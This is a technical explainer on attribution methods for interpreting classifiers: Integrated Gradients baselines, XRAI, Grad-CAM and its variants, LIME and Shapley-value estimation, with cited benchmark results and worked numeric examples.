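*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews other comparisons. Among them, Kindermans and colleagues found a baseline of zeros unreliable, and Arras and colleagues got better results with the mean image.

Tests that remove pixels also need a baseline, because they must replace the removed pixels with some value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 classifier and over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value. They also proved that this happens for a simple linear model, where gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal if the test replaces pixels with zero, but the plain gradient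 and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise. The reverse test, which restores pixels to an empty image, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. A blurred baseline may therefore do well partly because of the test used.

Judging the maps by how they look is no more reliable. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after altering each image so that the brightness of its top left corner encoded the answer. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, highlighted the digit, so its map looked far more convincing.

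Some researchers prefer to derive the baseline from the network. Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes, and propose an algorithm that searches for a suitable point there. They tested it only on synthetic data. For photographs, the idea conflicts with a warning from Sundararajan and colleagues that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a neutral score for "elephant". They ask for a baseline that contains no signal as well as having a score near zero, because attributions measured from the altered picture would include artefacts of the microscope.

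A picture that looks empty to people can fail this requirement. Picard and colleagues gave their classifier images made entirely of replacement values, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them. The second step of the procedure, running the network on the baseline, is therefore worth doing every time.

For some tasks, a meaningful alternative is a better baseline than an empty image. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains microscope-slide classifiers that receive each patch of tissue as a list of learned features. A list of zeros may happen to carry information for such a classifier, and the dataset average leans towards the more common class. The paper instead uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline for slides with tumours. The attributions then show only what distinguishes this tissue from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants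 to know.

Black is a poor default baseline for photographs in which dark areas may matter. The case for any single replacement is weaker than the case against black, and running two baselines that miss different features is a better use of time than searching for the best one.

### Noise along the path, and grouping pixels into regions

Averaging gradients along a path removes only some of the speckle. A straight path from a black baseline begins with very dark images, which are rare in the training data. It also introduces coarse shapes and fine texture at the same rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that introducing fine texture early causes erratic gradients, which then accumulate in the map.

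The effect can be severe for individual pixels. *XRAI* describes a simulated network with two pixels whose output peaks at 1.0 when both have the value 127 and varies randomly between 0 and 0.5 everywhere else. At the peak, a small change to either pixel would overturn the prediction, so both are essential. In some runs, Integrated Gradients gave one of them an attribution of zero, because the random outputs far from the peak had influenced the average.

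Sums over larger areas are more reliable. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, Integrated Gradients for "cat" scatters positive and negative pixels over both animals, but the total is positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside a box around the dog. *XRAI* turns this observation into an algorithm:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour, six times over, with settings that range from small segments to large ones. Widen each segment by five pixels so that it includes its own edges.
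2. Compute Integrated Gradients with black and white baselines.
3. Start with an empty mask and add the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area.
4. Repeat until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

Segments rank in the order they join the mask. Dividing each segment's total by its area keeps size alone from raising its rank. A segment of 100 pixels with a total of 3 ranks above one of 400 pixels with a total of 6.

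XRAI doesn't correct the attributions it adds up. If the baseline makes the attributions for dark pixels too small, XRAI will rank dark regions too low. Its regions also tend to look convincing even when the underlying attributions are poor, because the segments follow visible edges in the photograph and so have the outline of an object regardless of what the network computed.

Other methods still score individual pixels but integrate along a different path. Completeness holds on any continuous path, though most paths lose the straight line's guarantee that interchangeable pixels are treated equally. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) moves the least important pixels first and, in one example, leaves less noise around a flower pot than the straight path does. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and sharpens it. Kim and colleagues' spectral method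 adds the dominant shapes first and the fine texture last.

Kim and colleagues compared these paths with a score that is high if restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly raises the network's confidence and removing them quickly lowers it. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the straight path scored 0.159, the guided path 0.251, the blurred path 0.312 and their own spectral path 0.342. The blurred path started from a blurred image and the straight path from a black one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the path or the baseline made the difference. The gains also depend on the data. On photographs of flowers with VGG-16, the straight path scored 0.318 and the spectral path 0.322.

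Results for the guided path are contradictory. Kim and colleagues found it better than the straight path on all three of their ImageNet classifiers. Myana and colleagues found it worse on all six of theirs, because removing its top-ranked pixels did less damage than removing the straight path's. The two teams used different networks and may have replaced the removed pixels differently, which Picard and colleagues showed can alone reverse a ranking of methods.

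Myana and colleagues also propose a new method, which turns the squared gradients at each point on the path into weights and limits how unequal the weights can be. Across eleven networks, its maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method, but its average lead in the tests that remove or restore pixels was only 0.44%. The method also always gives some credit to pixels that the network ignores. In the four-pixel strip, with the paper's recommended setting, the first and fourth pixels would each receive about 0.17 of the 1.6, although changing either of them slightly has no effect anywhere on the path. The steadier maps are still useful if a person has to compare many of them.

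### Matching the choice to the image

The table lists situations that suit each choice and signs in the finished map that something has gone wrong.

| Choice | Suitable when | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The question is which tiny changes would move the score | Dots all over the image, or the same map for two classes |
| SmoothGrad | The question is the same, but the dots make the map unreadable | A map that changes with the noise level, or a nearly blank one for a confident prediction |
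| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | The evidence is bright and black really means "nothing there" | A dark object that appears as a hole in a bright surrounding |
| Black and white baselines | Dark and bright parts may both matter | Empty mid-grey areas |
| Blurred baseline | Texture or fine detail carries the evidence | Bright outlines around empty interiors |
| Average over training images | The question is how this image differs from typical ones | A bright background, or a map that changes from run to run |
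| XRAI | The image is a natural scene and regions are detailed enough | A neat region whose pixels have mixed signs and a total near zero |

A highlighted background is the hardest sign to interpret, because it may come from the baseline or from the network's real use of the background. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that averaging over training images often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant backgrounds. But Sundararajan and colleagues describe a butterfly photograph in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf, and they consider it plausible that the leaf contributed to the prediction. A second baseline helps to distinguish the two cases. If the highlight disappears when the user switches from a black baseline to a white one, the baseline probably caused it. If the highlight remains, the user can replace the background and run the network again. A large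 fall in the class score would then support the map.

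## Locating the evidence for one class with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are less detailed than pixel-level maps, but they can highlight different parts of the image for different classes.

### From class score to heatmap

For an image and a class c, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network and take the class score yᶜ, before the softmax.
2. Compute the derivative of yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
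3. Average the derivatives within each feature map. This gives one weight per map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Aᵏ is the k-th map and Z is its number of cells.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero (the ReLU step).
6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

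Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it represents objects and their parts but still has a spatial layout, which the fully connected layers after it lose.

Suppose this layer has only two feature maps, each with two rows of two cells. The first responds to a cat in the top left corner and has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). The second responds to a dog in the bottom right corner and has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2).

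| Class | Weights of the two maps | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 and −1 | 2, 0 / 0, −2 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 and 1 | −2, 0 / 0, 2 | 0, 0 / 0, 2 |

Both rows of the table use the same feature maps, so the change in weights alone moves the heatmap from the cat to the dog.

As with the plain gradient, dropping the signs of the derivatives makes the classes look alike. If Grad-CAM used the absolute value of every derivative, both classes could get the weights 0.5 and 1, and both heatmaps would be 2, 0 / 0, 2. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this variant located objects in ImageNet images slightly better than standard Grad-CAM, with an error of 58.2% against 59.7%. They point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the benchmark hardly measures class discrimination. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error to 75.0%.

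Rescaling removes all information about the amount of evidence. Weights of 0.005 and −0.01 would give the same picture for "cat" as 0.5 and −1. In one of the original demonstrations, the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. The researchers present this as robustness, but it also means a clean heatmap is not evidence that the network predicted the class. Anyone who shows such a map should include the class's score or probability next to it.

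To find evidence against a class, a user can reverse the signs of the derivatives in step 2. In the example, the map for "cat" then highlights the dog's cell. Grad-CAM also works with any other differentiable output, such as the score for an answer to a question about a picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

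### The limits of a coarse grid

VGG's 14 by 14 grid gives Grad-CAM only 196 values for a 224-pixel image, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation turns these values into smooth blobs that look more precise than they are. Each cell also receives input from an area much larger than its block, so a high value shows only roughly where the evidence is. Grad-CAM can miss thin objects entirely. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of bicycles that it failed to highlight, and suggest that the coarse grid was the cause.

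A user can estimate in advance whether the grid is fine enough by multiplying the fraction of the image that the target covers by the number of cells, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) do in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. The enlarged map has its peak at the centre of a cell, so a target narrower than a cell can lie between two centres and miss the peak whatever the weights are. To avoid this, the target should span about two cells in each direction, or four cells overall. That is 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid, but 8% on the 7 by 7 grid of EfficientNet-B0, a more recent convolutional network.

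They tested the rule on brain scans, using a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the scan on average, or 0.9 of a cell. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases, about as often as a randomly chosen pixel would. On ordinary photographs, where the objects covered 44% of the image on average, the peak fell inside the object's box 89% of the time.

Grad-CAM doesn't always succeed when a tumour covers more cells. Among two other kinds of brain tumour, meningiomas covered 3.0 cells and Grad-CAM hit them in 46.9% of cases, while gliomas covered 2.5 cells and it hit them in only 9.4%. Gliomas have indistinct edges and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use signs outside the outline that experts drew. If it does, even a map that correctly shows what the classifier used would miss the outline.

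Earlier layers have finer grids. A 28 by 28 grid has one cell per 8 by 8 pixels, and four times as many cells as the grid of VGG's last layer. However, earlier layers respond to edges and textures that occur all over an image, and a single weight per feature map can't separate an edge on the cat from a similar edge on the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization got steadily worse in earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps when their grids were the same size, but in earlier stages with finer grids, Grad-CAM no longer located the cat or the dog.

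Weighting each cell separately reduces this problem. On the brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the last layer with an earlier one of 30 by 30 cells. This raised the share of peaks inside the tumour from 25.8% to 43.3% when every cell had its own weight, but lowered it from 20.5% to 18.7% when each feature map had a single weight. An earlier layer is worth adding when the target is small, if the method weights cells individually. For objects that covered more than a third of a photograph, the same addition gained only one percentage point.

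### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the lost detail by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which differs from the plain gradient only in how the backward pass treats ReLU units. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at units whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. Suppose four units have activations of 2, 0, 1 and 3, and receive gradients of 1, 2, −1 and 0.5 from the layer above. The ordinary pass sends on 1, 0, −1 and 0.5, and the guided pass also changes the −1 to 0. Blocking negative gradients at every layer removes much of the speckle, along with any evidence against the class.

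Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears in fine detail and leaves out the dog.

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation, which looks nearly the same for every class, fills in the detail. If the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "tabby cat" both cover the whole animal, Guided Grad-CAM will show nearly the same stripes for both, so the stripes are poor evidence of why the network preferred one label. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) also notes that the combination inherits the drawbacks of discarding negative gradients. More seriously, guided backpropagation gives convincing pictures even for networks with random weights, because its rule partly reconstructs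 the input image. The Grad-CAM map alone is therefore a better guide to where the evidence is.

### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM on the 2015 ImageNet localization task. They drew a box around the largest connected area with values above 15% of the map's maximum. A result counted as correct only if the network predicted the right class and the box fitted the object.

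| Method | Localization error, one guess | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient with colour segmentation, VGG-16 | 61.1% | 30.4% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| Class activation mapping, modified VGG-16 | 57.2% | 33.4% |

Zhou and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), in 2016. CAM takes its weights directly from the classifier, so it needs a network that averages each feature map into one number and then applies a single linear layer. VGG has to be rebuilt and retrained to meet this requirement, which makes it less accurate.

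The localization error rates in the table include images that the network misclassified. Among correctly classified images, Grad-CAM placed the box correctly in 62% of cases, the plain gradient in 56%, and CAM in 64%. Grad-CAM's lower error than CAM in the table therefore came from leaving the network unchanged, while its lower error than the gradient came from better maps.

A second test was the pointing game, which normally checks only whether the highest point of a map falls on the named object. The Grad-CAM paper tested maps for the network's top five guesses, and also gave a method a point when the guessed object was absent and the map's maximum stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an older method that sends a winner-take-all signal back through the network, scored 60.30%. Because the scores combine locating objects that are present with rejecting guesses that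 are wrong, the ten-point gap doesn't show how much better Grad-CAM was at pointing.

In a test of class discrimination, 43 online workers saw explanations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and chose which kind each explanation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation conveyed nothing useful about the class and Guided Grad-CAM conveyed a modest amount. The study didn't include the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which is the better guide to class.

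In another study, 54 workers compared two networks' explanations of the same correct prediction and judged which network was more reliable. They favored the more accurate network with both methods, by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation on a scale from −2 to 2.

The test of faithfulness compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both maps ranked the parts of the image in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, with one ranking accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The occlusion map is also an imperfect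 reference because it changes with the size of the covering square. The comparison supports preferring Grad-CAM to guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that a Grad-CAM map predicts the effect of covering part of the image.

### When averaging cancels the evidence

The averaging in step 3 can hide evidence completely. For example, one feature map might have the values 3, 1 / 0, 0 and the derivatives 1, −1 / 0, 0. The average derivative is zero, so the map's weight is zero and Grad-CAM shows nothing, even though the first cell raises the score and the second lowers it. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative instead gives 3, −1 / 0, 0, which becomes 3, 0 / 0, 0 after the ReLU.

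Averaging can also highlight a cell that doesn't matter. If the derivatives are 1, 0 / 0, 0, the weight is 0.25 and the weighted map is 0.75, 0.25 / 0, 0. The second cell is highlighted even though changing it slightly would not affect the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed the cell-by-cell product to fix it. HiResCAM multiplies every activation by its derivative, adds the products across the feature maps, and applies the ReLU. This is gradient times input, computed at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

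Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a constant plus a sum of activations times fixed weights, which are the derivatives of the score. Before the ReLU, the cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus the constant. In the first example above, the feature map contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the score. The guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, so it doesn't increase the map's resolution.

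Many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each feature map just before their final layer. The derivative is then the same in every cell of a map, so averaging it loses nothing, and Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM give identical pictures. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ, but neither is guaranteed to show what the network used. HiResCAM therefore couldn't show whether VGG used the book in the greyhound photograph.

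The result also depends on where the program reads the activations. EfficientNet also averages its feature maps before the final layer, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues got different results from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on it because they read the values before the last activation function, where the derivatives still vary from cell to cell. On a network of this type, an engineer should read the activations immediately before the averaging step.

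HiResCAM's maps overlap less with the objects in photographs than Grad-CAM's do. Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 so that the methods would differ. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the object's outline, divided by their combined area. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. On an altered DenseNet, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. In a survey of 42 online workers on 250 pairs of maps, Grad-CAM's highlights looked larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes.

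Draelos and Carin argue that this doesn't count against HiResCAM as an explanation. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and overlaps little with the train. They are right that overlap can't measure faithfulness, though a user who wants to outline objects may still prefer Grad-CAM. Their comparison of correctness gives HiResCAM an error of exactly zero for every class, but the reference for "locations the model used" is the same calculation as HiResCAM. The support for the method therefore comes from the proof rather than from this comparison.

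They also show chest scans on which, for two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor would find the HiResCAM maps more plausible, but by their own argument, that doesn't show which maps are correct.

### Score-CAM, LayerCAM and Finer-CAM

Score-CAM avoids derivatives, which can be close to zero when the class score has levelled off. It enlarges each feature map, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the result, which darkens the areas where the map is inactive. The network's score for the darkened image determines the map's weight. In the cat and dog example, suppose the "cat" score is 5 when only the cat is visible and 1 when only the dog is. A softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the heatmap covers the cat.

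Score-CAM needs one forward pass per feature map, or 512 passes for a layer with 512 maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 7.5 seconds per image for Score-CAM and 0.9 for Grad-CAM. The darkened images may also be unlike anything in the training data. On images of blood cells infected with malaria, Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that Score-CAM and Grad-CAM disagreed over whole regions. With EfficientNet-B0, both marked the centre of the parasite but differed near its outer boundary, so either map alone would have made that boundary seem more certain than it was.

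LayerCAM keeps the derivatives but gives each cell its own weight, using zero wherever the derivative is negative. This makes earlier layers usable, but it discards evidence against the class before adding the maps. If a cell has activations of 3 and 4 in two maps, with derivatives of 1 and −1, HiResCAM computes 3 − 4 = −1 and leaves the cell blank, while LayerCAM gives it a value of 3.

When two bird species look alike, an ordinary heatmap for one species mostly marks features that both share. *Finer-CAM* (2025) instead differentiates yᶜ − γyᵈ, where d is the similar class and γ sets how strongly to subtract its score. Suppose one feature map responds to the bird's body and has weights of 1.0 and 0.9 for the two species, and another responds to a red patch and has weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Grad-CAM weights the body twice as heavily as the patch. With γ = 1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.7,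 so the heatmap emphasizes the patch. Finer-CAM is the right variant for a user who wants to know why the network chose one label over a close alternative, though the answer depends on which alternative the user picks.

### Comparisons from 2026

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, with several others on 859 brain scans and 1,401 photographs. It gives each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but keeps only the strongest patterns in the derivatives and also uses an earlier layer. The table shows how often each method's map peaked inside the target. The last column shows how closely the brain-scan maps resembled the originals after the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random ones. A value near 1 means that the map hardly depends on what that layer learned.

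| Method | Peak inside the tumour | Peak inside the object in a photograph | Correlation after randomizing the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 89.0% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 88.2% | 0.68 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 91.4% | 0.27 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 84.8% | 0.92 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 43.3% | 94.7% | 0.28 |

LayerCAM found more tumours than the other established methods, but its maps barely changed when the network could no longer classify anything, so they reflect the structure of the scan more than what the network based its classification on. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LayerCAM, because the researchers ran it only on the last layer and it is designed to use earlier layers too. Among the established methods, HiResCAM has the best overall record. It also did better than Grad-CAM on both sets of images in the tests that remove or restore pixels.

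The choice of method matters much more for small objects than for large ones, where all five methods give fairly similar results and switching from Grad-CAM helps little. SVD-Fusion CAM takes only 3% longer than Grad-CAM, but the evidence for it comes from its inventors and covers two networks of the same family.

Other studies show how much the ranking depends on the measure. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) derives a map by reconstructing the image for one class. On bird photographs, this map beat the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM by about 13 percentage points in the test that restores pixels and 25 in the test that removes them, but Score-CAM overlapped best with the birds' outlines. The two results are compatible because a small region can be enough for the network's decision without covering the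 whole bird. *NObSP* (2026) reports that a pixel-level faithfulness measure gave every CAM-family method a score near zero because the maps are too coarse for it, so the study judged the methods on regions instead.

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on this family of methods. They found that no way of weighting the feature maps guarantees faithfulness, high resolution and low computation together, and that the papers' results often can't be compared because the tests differ. But engineers can compare some of the methods on their own network. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM use the same activations and derivatives, so an engineer can compute all three from one forward and one backward pass, then look closely at the images on which the three maps disagree.

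## Explaining a black-box model with LIME and SHAP

A user without access to activations or derivatives can still hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. LIME and Kernel SHAP both do this and could use the same altered inputs, but they compute attributions from the recorded outputs in different ways.

### The LIME procedure

To explain the probability that a classifier gives to one class, Ribeiro and colleagues proceed as follows.

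1. Split the image into superpixels. In a text, the pieces are words instead.
2. Switch off a random selection of pieces. A list of ones and zeros, called a mask, records which pieces are on. Superpixels that are off turn grey, and words that are off disappear.
3. Run the classifier on the altered input and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Give each sample the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. Samples with many hidden pieces count less.
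6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks, with one weight per piece. A first fit, the lasso, penalizes large weights and so selects a small number of pieces, K. A second fit sets the weights of those K pieces.

In one demonstration, Inception labelled an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar". LIME's superpixels for that label included the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

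Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME against known answers. They trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Removing words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but weaker evidence that it works on deep networks.

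LIME can only detect effects that appear when pieces of the input are switched on and off. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. The linear model can also describe the classifier poorly, even close to the original input. A user can check this with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces.

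### What the settings change

The segmentation determines which pieces can receive credit. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) used a ResNet-50 classifier that sorted scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. The researchers ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with new random masks and measured how similarly the runs ranked the pieces. They also restored the pieces in order of rank. The last column of the table is high if this quickly brought back the class probability.

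| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Restoring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 cells | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Quickshift and SLIC group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which works for photographs but cuts across the layout of a page. Part of the difference in stability comes from the number of pieces. A 4 by 4 grid gave the most stable rankings even though it ignores the layout, and the rankings became less stable as the grid around the text boxes got finer. But the text boxes did best in the restoring test, so meaningful pieces seem to help too. The text boxes also showed that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known shortcut in this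 dataset that superpixels often obscured.

The replacement colour determines what counts as "off", as the baseline does in Integrated Gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while Telnoff and colleagues used black. A black rectangle on a white page adds a new object to the image, so the weights may partly reflect the classifier's response to the rectangles themselves. Running LIME again with white would show how much the weights depend on the colour.

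The kernel width determines how local the explanation is. With a narrow kernel, the weights mostly describe the effect of hiding one piece while the rest stay visible, whereas a wide kernel gives the average effect of a piece when many others are missing too. Locality also depends on how the masks are drawn. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, almost every sample hides between 15 and 35 of them, so the data contain hardly any lightly altered images. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by first choosing at random how many pieces to keep.

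More samples reduce the random variation between runs, but each sample requires a forward pass, and adding more doesn't correct a poor segmentation or replacement value. The number of pieces K affects only how much the explanation includes. A short list is easier to read, but it may include only one of two pieces that provide similar evidence.

Tabular data also requires a choice about whether to bin numerical columns. By default, the LIME library sorts each numerical column into four bins and estimates the effect of being in a given bin. With this option off, a weight is a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of the column. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared the two options on census data and found a median R² of 0.62 with bins and 0.55 without. The fit was better with bins, but the two kinds of weight measure different effects.

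### Shapley values

The Shapley value of feature i, its average added contribution over all orders of the n features, is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are on, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly these features come before i. In every order, the contributions add up to the output with all features on minus the output with none, so the Shapley values satisfy completeness. They are also the only attributions that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions.

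Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit in the same way. They asked 52 people to divide a prize among three men who scored 5, 4 and 0. The prize was $1 for each point of the highest score, or $5. The man who scored 5 adds $5 if he comes before the man who scored 4 and $1 if he comes after, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The other two men's Shapley values are $2 and $0. The most common answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the other methods' attributions. This supports Shapley values as an intuitive way to divide money, but it doesn't show that they describe a network's computation better.

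### One function, several answers

The table shows attributions for the model f = x₁ + 6·x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The model outputs 7 when all three features are on, 1 when x₁ is on and at least one of the others is off, and 0 when x₁ is off. Each method in the table computes its attributions from these outputs alone.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
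| Occlusion | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Linear fit, all eight masks weighted equally | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Linear fit, LIME's kernel with σ = 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Switching off any one of the three features removes the whole term 6·x₁·x₂·x₃, so occlusion credits each feature with all 6. The attributions add up to 19, but the output is 7.

The equally weighted fit averages a feature's effect over all settings of the other two. Switching on x₂ adds 6 if x₁ and x₃ are both on and nothing in the three other settings, an average of 1.5. Switching on x₁ adds 7 in one setting and 1 in the other three, an average of 2.5. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) call these averages Banzhaf values in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. With its intercept of −1.5, the fit predicts −1.5 for the empty input and 4 for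 the full one, but the true outputs are 0 and 7. A linear function can't reproduce the product term, and the fit isn't constrained to be correct at the input the user wants to explain.

LIME's kernel gives more weight to samples close to the full input. In the example, the squared distance is the number of features that are off. A very narrow kernel moves the attributions towards the occlusion values (7, 6, 6), and a very wide one moves them towards the equally weighted fit. The attribution of x₂ can therefore be anything from 1.5 to 6, depending on the kernel width, which reports often leave out.

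Shapley values average over the orders in which features are added, instead of over settings. x₂ comes last in a third of the orders and adds 6 each time, so its value is 2. The three features divide the 6 equally, and x₁ also gets the 1 that it contributes alone. The right row depends on the question. Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing one feature, while Shapley values divide the output among the features without counting anything twice.

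### How Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values

The formula for Shapley values contains no linear model, but a weighted linear fit gives the same answer if the weights are right. Lundberg and Lee proved that a mask with s of n features on must have the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of masks with s features on. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the fit to match the model's output at both.

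In the example, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3, so this fit differs from the equally weighted one only in its two forced points, which change the answer from (2.5, 1.5, 1.5) to (3, 2, 2). With more features, the weights vary too. With ten, for example, a mask with one feature on has 70 times the weight of a mask with five on. The weights are symmetrical, so a mask with one feature on has the same weight as a mask with one feature off, whereas LIME's kernel gives nearly empty inputs very little weight.

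Kernel SHAP runs the model on a random selection of masks and fits the weighted linear model to the results. It usually switches features off by replacing their values with those from several background rows, then averages the outputs. With 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, as in Patel's study, one explanation takes 60,000 model evaluations, compared with 1,500 for a single background row. If the selection includes every mask, the result is exact for the chosen background. This is often practical for tables with few features, since a dozen features have only 4,096 masks.

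With many features, the choice of masks strongly affects accuracy. A standard improvement is paired sampling, which runs each mask together with its opposite. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why this works. Its method adds products of features to the linear model so that it can represent interactions. The paper proves that ordinary Kernel SHAP with paired masks gives exactly the same estimates as a model with all products of two features, without fitting those products.

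Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how often each mask appears. Their method first chooses the number of features to switch on, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many features at random. On average, its error was about half that of Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP library. Witter and colleagues also fitted a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs, computed the trees' Shapley values, and corrected them for the remaining errors. This reduced the error by a factor of up to 6.5 compared with Kernel SHAP. But with few masks, the trees have too little data to learn from, and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

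### Sampled orders and the other SHAP variants

Sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. The user draws random orders of the features, switches the features on one at a time in each order, and averages the change in the model's output that each feature causes. In the example, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the attributions (1, 0, 6), and the order x₂, x₃, x₁ gives (7, 0, 0). Averaging over all six orders gives (3, 2, 2).

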